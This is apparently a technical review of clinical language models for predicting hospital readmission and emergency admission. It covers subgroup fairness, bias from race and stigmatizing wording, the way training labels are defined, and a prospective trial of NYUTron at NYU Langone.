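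| C | 50 patients at 0.20, 5 return | 50 patients at 0.80, 20 return | 0.70 | 0.25 | 80% |
| D | 80 patients at 0.05, 4 return | 20 patients at 0.80, 16 return | 0.88 | 0 | 80% |

Groups B, C and D each differ from A in essentially one respect. In B, every score is accurate and the ranking is about as good as in A, but half of the returning patients get no call because they belong to the large low-risk majority. In C, the scores are twice as high as they should be, but the hospital calls the same patients as in A. In D, the ranking is much better, but recall and the accuracy of the scores are the same as in A.

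To reach the missed patients in B, the hospital would have to call people with a 10% risk while leaving out people in A with the same risk. Whether that would be fair can't be determined from statistics alone. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues that some differences in performance matter more ethically than others. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models by subgroup, requires the main metric to match the decision the score is used for. For follow-up calls, that metric would usually be recall at the cut-off, but published results for readmission models mostly cover how well the models rank patients by risk.

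### Age, illness and insurance

Rahman and colleagues' study of ClinicLLM gives the most detailed breakdown for a model with BioClinicalBERT's architecture. These results are from the later test, after fine-tuning on data from all four hospitals together. Rahman and colleagues measured other illnesses with the Charlson index, a score based on diagnosis codes for chronic diseases.

| Patients | Fine-tuning notes | Readmission rate | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE |
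|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government insurance | 54,705 | 20.3% | 0.652 | 0.327 | 0.22 |
| Private insurance | 105,328 | 11.2% | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.22 |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 16,707 | 8.5% | 0.808 | 0.239 | 0.26 |
| Aged 35 to 60 | 40,937 | 11.3% | 0.747 | 0.311 | 0.21 |
| Over 60 | 79,858 | 20.0% | 0.648 | 0.321 | 0.22 |
| Other illnesses: low | 110,258 | 9.4% | 0.748 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Other illnesses: moderate | 21,830 | 20.3% | 0.669 | 0.337 | 0.22 |
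| Other illnesses: high | 25,160 | 27.1% | 0.614 | 0.379 | 0.20 |
| Other illnesses: severe | 4,525 | 33.0% | 0.581 | 0.433 | 0.19 |

The model's calibration is not necessarily worse for groups in which it ranks patients less accurately. Its calibration error is the same for patients with government insurance and those with private insurance, although its AUROC differs by 0.11 between the two groups. Among the sickest patients, its ranking is the least accurate but its calibration error is the smallest. The study doesn't report recall by group, so it doesn't show which groups' readmissions the model would miss most often.

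Part of the model's overall AUROC comes from easy comparisons, such as between a frail 85-year-old and a healthy 25-year-old. Those pairs are absent among patients over 60, so a low AUROC within that group does not prove that the model handles the group's notes badly. The model is still weak at choosing between patients over 60, who account for about 69% of readmissions at the rates in the table and would get most of the calls.

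The government insurance group includes Medicare, whose patients are mostly older, and Medicaid. Rahman and colleagues do not report insurance results within age groups, so the gap of 0.11 could reflect age, poverty or both.

AUPRC rises with illness while AUROC falls because it depends on how many patients return. Suppose a hospital sets a separate cut-off for the least ill and the most ill patients, so that it catches half of the returning patients in each group. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width with the reported AUROCs, the results per 1,000 patients would be:

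- Among the least ill, 94 return. The software flags 47 of them and about 156 of the 906 others, so precision is 23%.
- Among the most ill, 330 return. The software flags 165 of them and about 259 of the 670 others, so precision is 39%.

As patients get sicker, the false-positive rate rises from 17% to 39%, which is reflected in the lower AUROC. Precision still rises because more of the sicker patients are readmitted. AUPRC rises too, but guessing would give 0.33 in the sickest group and 0.094 in the least ill, so the model's AUPRC is only 1.3 times that of guessing in the sickest group, compared with 2.6 times in the least ill. The higher AUPRC is therefore weak evidence for Rahman and colleagues' view that the model is comparatively better at finding true readmissions in sicker patients.

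### Results by race, and very small groups

The AUROC was 0.727 for White patients, 0.717 for Black patients and 0.766 for Asian patients. It was lowest for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, at 0.578, and highest for American Indians and Alaska Natives, at 0.813. Neither extreme is reliable, because both groups probably had few readmissions in the test. The paper lists 704 fine-tuning notes for Pacific Islanders but does not give the number of test notes. If they made up the same share of the roughly 20,600 notes in the later test, they had about 90 test notes and eight readmissions. The 95% confidence interval for their AUROC would then be roughly 0.36 to 0.79, which ranges from worse than guessing to better than the overall result. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, who would have had about ten readmissions, the interval would be about 0.65 to 0.98.

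The difference of 0.01 between Black and White patients is also well within the margin of error, which is about 0.03 for Black patients alone. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless list Black patients among the groups for whom the model generalizes poorly. They also report a readmission rate of 23.0% for Asian patients, which is probably a misprint. The rates by hospital, age and insurance all imply an overall rate of about 14.3%, and the rates by race give the same overall rate only if the Asian rate was about 13%.

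The clearest figures on missed readmissions come from a model that does not use language modelling. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested boosted decision trees on 62,285 cases from MIMIC-IV. With the same cut-off for every patient, the model missed 38.6% of White patients and 38.7% of Black patients who were readmitted, and the rates for all racial groups were within 3.4 percentage points of each other. The largest AUROC gap, between insurance groups, was 0.030. By these measures the errors were evenly spread, but the model missed more than a third of readmitted patients in every racial group.

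### Departments

NYUTron's results varied even more by department than ClinicLLM's did by age. On the later discharge notes, Jiang and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.80 overall, but 0.901 in neurology, 0.680 in internal medicine outside oncology and 0.638 in oncology. A hospital using NYUTron on its general medical wards should therefore expect an AUROC closer to 0.68 than to 0.80.

Jiang and colleagues leave the causes to future work. One possible cause is that many internal medicine patients have several chronic illnesses, like the ClinicLLM patients whom the model ranked least accurately. Differences between departments may also raise the overall AUROC. If few neurology patients return and many oncology patients do, a model can score well across the hospital by recognizing the department from the note, but this does not help a nurse judge which of two oncology patients is more likely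 to return.

NYUTron did best for patients aged 10 to 40. Its AUROC then fell with each decade of age and was lowest for patients aged 80 to 90. That was the largest age group in the test, so a shortage of notes can't explain the drop. Jiang and colleagues suggest the reason is that older patients have more complex illnesses. Among the five most common racial categories, the model did best for Chinese patients and worst for Black patients, though they call the variation mild. ClinicLLM showed a similar pattern by age, but this is only partly independent confirmation because it uses NYUTron's pretrained weights and notes from the same hospitals.

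### Changing the description of the patient

In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022) tested whether a model responds to a patient's stated age, gender or ethnicity. Comparing real groups can't show this, because the groups also differ in their illnesses. So the researchers made several versions of each of 9,829 MIMIC-III admission notes, for example describing the patient as a man, a woman or transgender, and left the rest of the note alone. They then compared the versions' average predictions of death in hospital and of diagnoses at discharge.

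The three models were BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT, not BioClinicalBERT. BioClinicalBERT builds directly on BioBERT. CORe is BioBERT with further training on clinical notes, medical articles and case studies, aimed at patient outcomes. PubMedBERT was trained only on biomedical papers.

Most changes in the predicted risk of death were small. With CORe, the average was 24.5% for men, 23.9% for women and 22.9% for patients described as transgender. Adding an ethnicity lowered the average by less than one percentage point in all three models. These averages could mask larger changes for individual patients, especially if some rose and others fell. The choice of model affected the average far more than the patient description did. On the unedited notes, the three models had similar AUROCs (0.826 to 0.843), but their average predicted risks were about 12% for BioBERT, 24% for CORe and 33% for PubMedBERT,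 so at most one of them can match the actual death rate.

The predicted diagnoses raised more specific concerns:

- With CORe and BioBERT, the words "African American" lowered the predicted probability of many diagnoses, which could lead a doctor to order fewer tests.
- With PubMedBERT, they raised the probability of hypertension and drug abuse.
- PubMedBERT also gave transgender patients lower probabilities for most diagnoses, after training data with only seven transgender mentions.

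Some effects were medically sensible, such as BioBERT's lower probability of urinary tract disorders in men.

BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed with age until the note gave an age over 90. All three models tested gave a higher risk of irregular heartbeat at 73 than at 74, which suggests that they treat each age as a separate word rather than a point on a scale. BioClinicalBERT has the same vocabulary as BioBERT, so it may well have the same weakness.

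Beyond that, we can infer little about readmission from these results. The models had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, yet differences in pretraining alone made their predictions change differently after the same edit. Fine-tuning for readmission would alter these changes again because old age, for instance, can raise the risk of dying without raising the risk of readmission by the same amount. A hospital could apply the method to its own readmission model in an afternoon, since it needs no new labels.

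### What pretraining on hospital notes adds

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, examined the pretraining stage of a model closely related to BioClinicalBERT. They started from SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes.

A well-known example of racial bias comes from SciBERT, before any training on hospital notes. The model was given a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", with the place where staff sent the patient hidden. It filled in "hospital" for a "caucasian" or "white" patient and "prison" for an "african american" or "black" patient. The example shows that a model can learn such associations from scientific text, but it isn't evidence about hospital notes from Boston.

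For gender, Zhang and colleagues did measure the effect of the notes. They calculated how much the medical context raised or lowered the probability of male and female words in sentences such as "this is a 45 yo [gender] with a pmh (past medical history) of diabetes". The difference between male and female words was significant in two of eight topics for SciBERT and in seven for the clinical model. With hypertension, which is about equally common in men and women, the clinical model favoured male words. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the notes, where 56% of the patients with hypertension were men. That explanation does not fit mental illness, where the model also favoured male words even though most of the patients in the notes were women.

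*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (2022) also found an association between depression and men, although depression is more common in women. It measured less gender bias in a clinical BERT than in BioWordVec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

Biased completions may not affect risk scores, so Zhang and colleagues also tested their model on 57 prediction tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital and the rest were to predict diagnoses. None involved readmission. They kept the language model fixed and trained a classifier on its vectors, the patient's age and measures of how ill the patient was. For each task they compared recall and specificity between groups. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

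| Comparison | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Share of these favouring the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 13 of 57 | 62% |
| English speakers and others | 7 | 29% |
| Black patients and others | 5 | 20% |
| Hispanic patients and others | 7 | 0% |
| Medicare patients and others | 33 | 85% |
| Medicaid patients and others | 20 | 20% |

With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would be significant by chance, so the five gaps for Black patients are weak evidence on their own. There are far too many insurance gaps to be explained by chance, but the Medicare result looks much like the difference between groups A and B in the invented example. Medicare patients had higher recall in most tasks with a gap, and lower specificity in 94% of the 48 tasks where specificity differed. The classifier flagged more of them whether or not they had the condition, as expected with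 a single cut-off when one group is older and sicker. This unequal recall can still harm the other patients, but it doesn't show that the model learned a prejudice.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove gender from the vectors during pretraining by penalizing the model whenever a second network could identify the patient's gender from them. The number of tasks with a recall gap fell from 13 to 9, and the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. A new classifier trained afterwards could still identify gender from the vectors.

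### Race in notes that do not mention it

Deleting the words for race from notes does not remove the information about race either. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to tell Black from White patients. The AUROC was 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia University's hospital in New York. After they also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, it was still 0.73 on MIMIC-III. They left out clinical BERT models because some had already been trained on these notes. A combination of logistic regression and decision trees gave the best results, so even a simple model can predict race from the notes.

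Some of the clues to a patient's race are medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others may reflect differences in care. "Reddened" and "bruising" were clues that a patient was White, although nurses should record skin damage in patients of any race. The word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. In one case, adding to the note that a family was "loving and caring" changed SciBERT's prediction from Black to White.

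Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to judge race from ten of the notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The test does not establish the paper's conclusion that doctors cannot detect what the model can detect, because the researchers picked four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The model itself would score about 50% on them.

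A model's ability to infer race becomes harmful when the training labels are already unequal, as in a well-known algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of need. Adam and colleagues simulated this with real notes and an invented treatment that eligible Black patients received less often. The trained model was not given the patients' race, but when the gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, it recommended the treatment to Black patients 3 points less often. With a gap of 30 points, it recommended the treatment to them almost 10 points less often.

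Readmission labels could be unequal in a similar way. A patient who returns to a different hospital, or stays home because they cannot get care, is labeled 0 even if they are as sick as a patient who is readmitted. If this happens more often in one group, a model that recognizes the group from the notes could learn to give its members lower scores. Checking calibration against the same labels would not reveal the problem.

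### Stigmatizing language

The words that pointed to Black patients in Adam's study included "difficult" in Boston and "demanding" in New York. Larger studies have since measured how often clinicians use such language, and their results depend heavily on the definition. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked for terms that cast doubt on a patient's credibility in 13 million notes from 2016 to 2023, and HealthDay gives their figure as 0.82%. But *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* counted traditional words such as "denies" and "complains" as expressions of doubt, and found such expressions in most of its 54,936 notes.

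All three studies found more of this language in notes about Black patients. In Beach's data, the odds of such language were 29% higher for Black patients than for White patients, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. If a model is trained on such notes, its training data will therefore contain these words more often in notes about Black patients.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, tested how stigmatizing words affect predictions of death in intensive care. They trained a small Transformer, the same type of network as BERT, on MIMIC-III notes without pretraining. Describing a patient as Black lowered the predicted risk by about 16%, while "Caucasian" hardly changed it. The difference almost disappeared without the stigmatizing words. Removing these words before training on notes from the first 24 hours reduced the gap in F1 score between Black and White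 patients from 2.97 to 0.05 percentage points.

The effect on overall accuracy was much smaller. Removing the words only from the test notes raised the share of deaths the model predicted correctly from 57.3% to 58.3%. The word list is also so broad that it matches 21.5% of all notes. It includes "compliant", "narcotics" and "habit". Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who fell down some steps, lost consciousness and woke up "combative". The word may describe a symptom of a head injury, in which case deleting it would remove medical information.

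Nobody seems to have measured how words like "noncompliant" affect BioClinicalBERT's readmission scores, and it is uncertain whether they raise or lower them. "Noncompliant" might raise the score, because patients who miss their medicines are more likely to be readmitted. A higher score could get the patient a helpful phone call, or the model could learn to treat a nurse's opinion as a medical fact.

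Much larger models have the same weakness. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They kept the test results and vital signs the same but changed neutral phrases into ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. "Still has 10/10 pain", for example, became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". One such sentence shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's stated race, age or gender, so a test that only swaps those details, as van Aken's does, can miss the effect of wording.

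Letting the models reason longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking them to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because they often failed to recognize the stigmatizing phrases. A detector trained to find such phrases could also work less well for some patient groups than for others. To study this, Xue, Chayko and Singh annotated 754 notes from MIMIC-IV, 366 of them about transgender and other gender-expansive patients (*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, 2026).

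## Predicting admission from emergency department notes

A readmission model uses the record of a finished hospital stay. In an emergency department, the first text about a patient is usually a short triage note. *Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and BERT (Large Language Model) Approaches* (Patel, Timsina and colleagues, 2024) reports a median length of 19 words at five New York hospitals. Such notes fit easily within BioClinicalBERT's token limit and don't need to be cut or split, but they give the model little information. The prediction is also useful only for the few hours until a physician decides whether to admit the patient.

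### What the label records

The physician's decision to admit a patient or send them home is also the training label. Patients who were admitted are labeled 1 and patients who went home are labeled 0, whether or not they needed admission.

Physicians differ widely in how often they admit similar patients. Coussens and Ly (2024), in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, compared 2,098 physicians at 105 emergency departments for US veterans. Among patients with chest pain, physicians at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6% and those at the 10th percentile 32.6%, after adjustment for triage level, age, sex, room and time of arrival. Patients seen by high-admitting physicians had not been sicker beforehand and were no less likely to die within a year. When admitted, they were also more likely to leave the hospital within 24 hours. A model trained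 on these decisions would give a typical patient with chest pain a score between the two rates. That score is a reasonable forecast when the physician is unknown, but it does not measure whether the patient needs to be admitted.

Adding the physician's identity to a model may not improve its predictions much. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (Brown, Marostica and Martini, 2026) tested this with ten models that used coded triage data from a Mayo Clinic hospital in Phoenix. Busy clinicians there admitted between 24.3% and 39.9% of their patients, yet adding identity raised the best model's AUROC only from 0.8906 to 0.8911. Brown and colleagues conclude that admission rates differed because the clinicians saw different patients. But real differences in how readily clinicians admit patients could produce the same result. The clinicians'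 rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, while individual patients' risks range from almost 0 to almost 100%, so a clinician's habits would seldom change which of two patients ranks higher.

Hospitals also define admission differently. Brown's group counts an observation stay as an admission. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does not count it, because emergency staff run the observation units at the New York hospitals in the study. A patient kept overnight for observation with chest pain would therefore be labelled as admitted in Phoenix but not in New York.

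The number of free beds can affect the label too. *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department* (Blom, Jonsson and colleagues, 2014) found that, across 118,668 visits to a hospital in Helsingborg, Sweden, the odds of admission were 26% lower when occupancy was above 105% than when it was below 95%. A patient with a 50% chance of admission at the lower occupancy would have a 43% chance at the higher one. Blom and colleagues suggest that physicians either sent home people who would have benefited from a bed, or admitted people who did not need one when beds were free. According to *The probability of readmission within 30 days of hospital discharge*, crowding did not lead to more unplanned returns within 72 hours, which slightly favours the second explanation.

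Tolestam Heyman, Engström and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department*, found no such decline in 89,503 visits to two other Swedish hospitals. Average occupancy there was 87%, against about 95% in Helsingborg, so beds may rarely have been scarce enough to affect admissions. Where the decline does occur, a model that uses only triage notes would predict too many admissions on the most crowded days, because the notes do not record occupancy.

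Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) found in *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission* that adjusted admission rates in Medicare claims from 2016 to 2019 also differed by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by whether the patient had Medicaid. As with readmission labels, a model will reproduce any part of these differences that comes from unequal treatment. Predictions can also influence later labels. If the hospital reserves a bed because of a prediction, the physician may be more willing to admit the patient, and the prediction would then count as correct in the next round of training.

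### Triage notes at Mount Sinai

Patel and colleagues fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on triage notes from four Mount Sinai hospitals and tested it at a fifth, in Queens, using data from 2017 to 2022. They report 1,391,988 adult patients, but this is probably the number of visits, since Nover's later data from the same system contain 2.4 million visits by only 817,644 people.

The group compared BioClinicalBERT with three simpler models: logistic regression on tf-idf-weighted word counts, boosted decision trees on word counts, and a recurrent network that starts from word vectors pretrained on biomedical text.

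| Training notes | BioClinicalBERT | Logistic regression | Recurrent network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| About 1,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

BioClinicalBERT's AUROC was only 0.01 higher than logistic regression's at every dataset size. Extra data made a larger difference, so logistic regression with 100,000 notes did better than BioClinicalBERT with 10,000.

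With 10,000 training notes, the lead could be due to chance. The test set was a fifth the size of the training set, or about 2,000 patients, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of nearly 0.03. The largest test set, with about 200,000 patients, is big enough to detect a difference of 0.01, but the paper rounds to two decimals, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02.

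Training BioClinicalBERT cost about $80 on a rented graphics processor. Patel and colleagues conclude that logistic regression may be good enough for hospitals with limited resources. The conclusion is sound, but $80 is a weak reason for it. Specialised hardware and staff who can maintain the model are likely to cost more, and the paper does not estimate either cost.

The paper's other measures can mislead. BioClinicalBERT has a higher AUROC than logistic regression, but with the full training set its recall was only 39%, compared with 71% for logistic regression. The precision figures imply that about 17% of the test patients were admitted. Out of 1,000 arrivals, BioClinicalBERT would therefore identify 66 of the 170 admissions, and logistic regression would identify 121.

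BioClinicalBERT's low recall of 0.39 is caused by the cut-off. Patel and colleagues say they used the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of recall and specificity. With a specificity of 0.96, BioClinicalBERT's sum was 1.35. When they repeated admitted patients' notes in training to give those patients more weight, the AUROC was still 0.85 but the sum was 1.53 (recall 0.75, specificity 0.78). The first cut-off was evidently far from the best one, so a hospital should not conclude from the recall of 0.39 that BioClinicalBERT misses more admissions.

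The words most closely linked to admission suggest what such models learn. "Sent" had the strongest link, with 3.6 times the odds of admission, while "EMS" (emergency medical services) and "BIBA" (brought in by ambulance) were each linked to roughly double the odds. A nurse probably writes "sent" when a clinic or nursing home has referred the patient, so the word reflects another professional's judgement. It is a useful clue, but a model that depends on it could underestimate the risk of someone who is just as ill and came in alone. The paper measured these links in the notes and did not test how much BioClinicalBERT relies on them.

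### Deterioration at Salford

Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024) report much better results for a different task in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*. They used 174,393 records from Salford Royal Hospital in Britain. All the patients had already been taken into acute care, either on the acute medical unit or as same-day emergency patients. The models predicted which of them would die in hospital or need critical care within 24 hours of arrival, which happened to about 5%.

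The comparator was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which British hospitals calculate from vital signs. The core data in the table are demographics, vital signs, five blood tests, the main diagnosis and details of the admission. The extended data add more blood tests and scores for frailty and other illnesses. Random guessing would give an average precision (a form of AUPRC) of about 0.05.

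| Model | Inputs | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | Vital signs | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Decision trees | Core data | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Decision trees | Extended data | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| BioClinicalBERT | Triage text and demographics | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| BioClinicalBERT | Core data | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| BioClinicalBERT | Extended data | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| BioClinicalBERT | Core data and triage text | 0.92 | 0.98 |
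| BioClinicalBERT | Extended data and triage text | 0.92 | 0.97 |

At a specificity of 0.99, the best model had a recall (sensitivity) of 0.92, against 0.13 for NEWS. That comparison puts NEWS at a disadvantage, because hospitals do not use it at such a strict cut-off. At a score of 5 or more, NEWS had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.18, which implies a specificity of about 0.92. At the same recall, BioClinicalBERT had a much higher precision of 0.85. Out of 1,000 patients, both would flag 16 of the 50 who deteriorated, but NEWS would also flag about 73 patients who did not deteriorate, and BioClinicalBERT about three.

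NEWS is a fair comparator for testing whether a new tool would improve on what hospitals now use, but a poor one for judging the value of triage notes or of a language model. Staff can calculate NEWS by hand, it was not fitted to Salford's patients, and, as Watson and colleagues point out, guidance does not recommend using it alone for triage. BioClinicalBERT had many more inputs and years of local training data. Comparing the same model with and without the text is a better way to judge the text's value, and adding the text raised average precision from 0.80 to 0.92.

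Even that comparison depends on when staff recorded the other inputs. The core data include the main diagnosis and the admission specialty. Watson and colleagues say they used only admission data, but hospitals normally assign a specialty after deciding to admit the patient. The diagnoses came from ICD-10 codes, which hospitals often assign after the stay. If that happened here, a diagnosis such as cardiac arrest could reveal the outcome.

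The study does not settle whether the diagnosis names gave away the outcome, but two results make this worth checking. Without triage text, BioClinicalBERT relied more on the diagnosis, the presenting complaint and the specialty. It also did twice as well as decision trees on the same core data, although the trees did slightly better on the extended data. The group had turned the diagnosis codes into English names, which a language model can use more easily than a decision tree can. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026) describes a similar leak from later laboratory results and avoids it by using only data from before those results.

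The most relevant result for triage is therefore the score of 0.55 from triage text and demographics. The paper's discussion attributes a score of 0.92 to the notes alone, but in its results table only models that also had the coded data reached that score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model using text and demographics flagged about a third of all patients, including 91% of those who deteriorated, with a precision of 13%.

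Repeat patients are less of a problem. The 174,393 records belong to 86,215 people, so a model might recognise a patient from an earlier visit. Watson and colleagues trained on the earlier two-thirds of the records and tested on the rest, then repeated the test without patients who had visited before. Performance was similar, so recognising individual patients does not explain the high scores. The test would not reveal a leak from the diagnosis or specialty, because new patients have those fields too.

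### What each error does

The consequences of an error depend on who uses the score. If a bed manager uses it to plan, a missed admission leaves the patient waiting in the emergency department because nobody has prepared a bed. Nover and colleagues cite a study in which 17.4% of intensive care patients died after a delayed transfer, compared with 12.9% of those without a delay. After a false alarm, another patient waits while staff hold a bed for someone who goes home.

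If a physician uses the score as advice, a score that is too low could contribute to a decision to send home a patient who then gets worse, and one that is too high could lead to an unnecessary stay. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* describes the risk of infection and loss of physical function from such a stay. In Salford's task, a miss could leave a patient who is about to deteriorate waiting with everyone else, and a false alarm would take a senior doctor away from other patients.

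Nover and colleagues show how the two errors trade off. They combined BioClinicalBERT's score for the triage note with decision trees that use coded data, including past diagnoses and visits. The training data ended in December 2023, and the test covered 46,912 visits to six Mount Sinai emergency departments in September and October 2024. Triage nurses recorded their own predictions for the same patients. BioClinicalBERT alone had an AUROC of 0.862, the decision trees alone 0.875, and the combination 0.894.

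| Prediction | Admissions caught | Admissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, cut-off 0.1 | 8,607 | 516 | 16,026 |
| Combined model, cut-off 0.3 | 6,455 | 2,668 | 4,195 |
| Combined model, cut-off 0.5 | 4,137 | 4,986 | 1,230 |
| Nurses | About 5,910 | About 3,210 | About 5,400 |

At a cut-off of 0.3, the combined model produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the nurses. The nurses' accuracy was 81.6%, hardly better than the 80.6% that predicting no admissions would have achieved. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* reports that nurses in Ontario were right 85.8% of the time but identified only 30 to 40% of admissions.

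Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve its accuracy (86.2% with them, 86.7% without). However, the test used a crude majority vote between the model and the nurse, which predicted admission only when both did. Giving the nurse's prediction less weight than the model's might have shown some benefit.

*From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language tools for emergency departments, criticises the field for optimising AUROC when missed admissions and false alarms are not equally harmful. A hospital can weight the two errors differently when it chooses a cut-off. If it considers a missed admission twice as bad as a false alarm, 0.3 gives the lowest weighted total of errors among the nine cut-offs Nover's group reports. If it considers them equally bad, 0.4 gives the lowest total.

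### Larger language models

General language models without local training have recommended admission for far too many patients. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave physicians' first notes from 1,000 emergency visits to GPT-4-turbo. With the simplest prompt, it recommended admission for 237 of the 238 patients who were admitted, but also for 568 of the 762 who were not. The best of four prompts raised its accuracy from 43% to 58%, compared with 83% for a resident physician.

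Later models both overpredict and underpredict admission. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. These are their approximate results for three of the models, with the earlier results for comparison.

| Study | Who predicted | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
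| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, best prompt | 98% | 45% |
| Williams and colleagues | Resident physician | 63% | 90% |
| Nedos and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 76% |
| Nedos and colleagues | Qwen 3 | 79% | 57% |
| Nedos and colleagues | GPT-5 Instant | Under 25% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 4's figures are close to those of BioClinicalBERT at Mount Sinai after balanced training (75% and 78%), although Claude had no training on local records. The comparison is loose because the patients differed and the Greek cases often included vital signs. The models in Thessaloniki also output only yes or no, so a hospital could not adjust a cut-off to suit its bed capacity. GPT-5 Instant would have missed more than three-quarters of admissions.

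Stronger models have since replaced all of these and may well do better. But if two physicians would disagree about whether to admit the same patient, no model can predict both decisions from the note alone.

Local data helped in both studies that combined a large model with simpler ones. *Evaluating the accuracy of a state-of-the-art large language model* (2024) reports that at Mount Sinai, GPT-4 alone had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.88 for BioClinicalBERT combined with decision trees. Mount Sinai's *AI Spotlight Leveraging Generative AI to Predict ER Admissions* reports that GPT-4 reached 0.874 when it also received similar past cases and the older models' probabilities, which is no better than the 0.88 those models reached without it. In *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department* (2025), a language model alone also scored 0.79. A version adapted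 to the task reached 0.847, and combining it with logistic regression and decision trees gave 0.888. The language model does seem to have contributed in that study, but the analysis covered only 250 patients.

There is much less evidence on small generative models, which a hospital could also run on its own computers, like BioClinicalBERT. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on exam questions and research abstracts. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) used hospital records of 2,083 cases from MIMIC-IV. After fine-tuning, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were better at assigning triage levels and choosing specialists than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not fine-tuned.

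Neither study tested admission. The second could not easily have done so, because it took each patient's history from a discharge note, which exists only for patients who stayed in hospital. The doctor who writes that history also knows much more than a triage nurse does, so the triage results may be better than they would be with notes written when patients arrive.

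## A prospective trial, and the checks required in live use

The readmission results so far come from old records with known outcomes. Between January and April 2022, Jiang and colleagues ran NYUTron on new discharge notes at NYU Langone as physicians signed them, then counted the patients who returned. NYUTron shares BioClinicalBERT's design, so the trial gives a good idea of what running such a model involves. BioClinicalBERT would probably be less accurate, as it was when both were fine-tuned on the Boston notes.

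### Thirteen thousand flags in four months

When a physician signed a discharge summary, the hospital's record software sent the text to a dedicated server. The server kept the first 512 tokens, computed a probability and stored it. The notes averaged about 1,180 words, so the model used roughly the first third of a typical note.

A score of 0.07 or more counted as a prediction of readmission. The group had chosen this cut-off because it caught more than 80% of readmissions in earlier validation data. The paper reports precision but not the number of flags, so the flag counts below are calculated from precision and may be off by a few.

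| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | 10,389 | 13,081 |
| Not flagged | 579 | 15,626 | 16,205 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

Recall was 82.3% and precision 20.6%. The AUROC was 0.787, slightly below the 0.799 on notes from the second half of 2021. The software flagged 45% of all discharges, or about 109 patients a day, and 87 of those 109 were not readmitted.

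The flags were still informative. About 21% of flagged patients were readmitted, compared with 3.6% of the others. Picking the same number of patients (13,081) at random would have found about 1,460 of the readmissions instead of 2,692.

The list was so long because Jiang's group, unlike Huang and colleagues, prioritized recall over precision. The cut-off of 0.07 is below the overall readmission rate of 11%, so if the scores accurately estimate risk, some flagged patients were less likely to be readmitted than the average patient.

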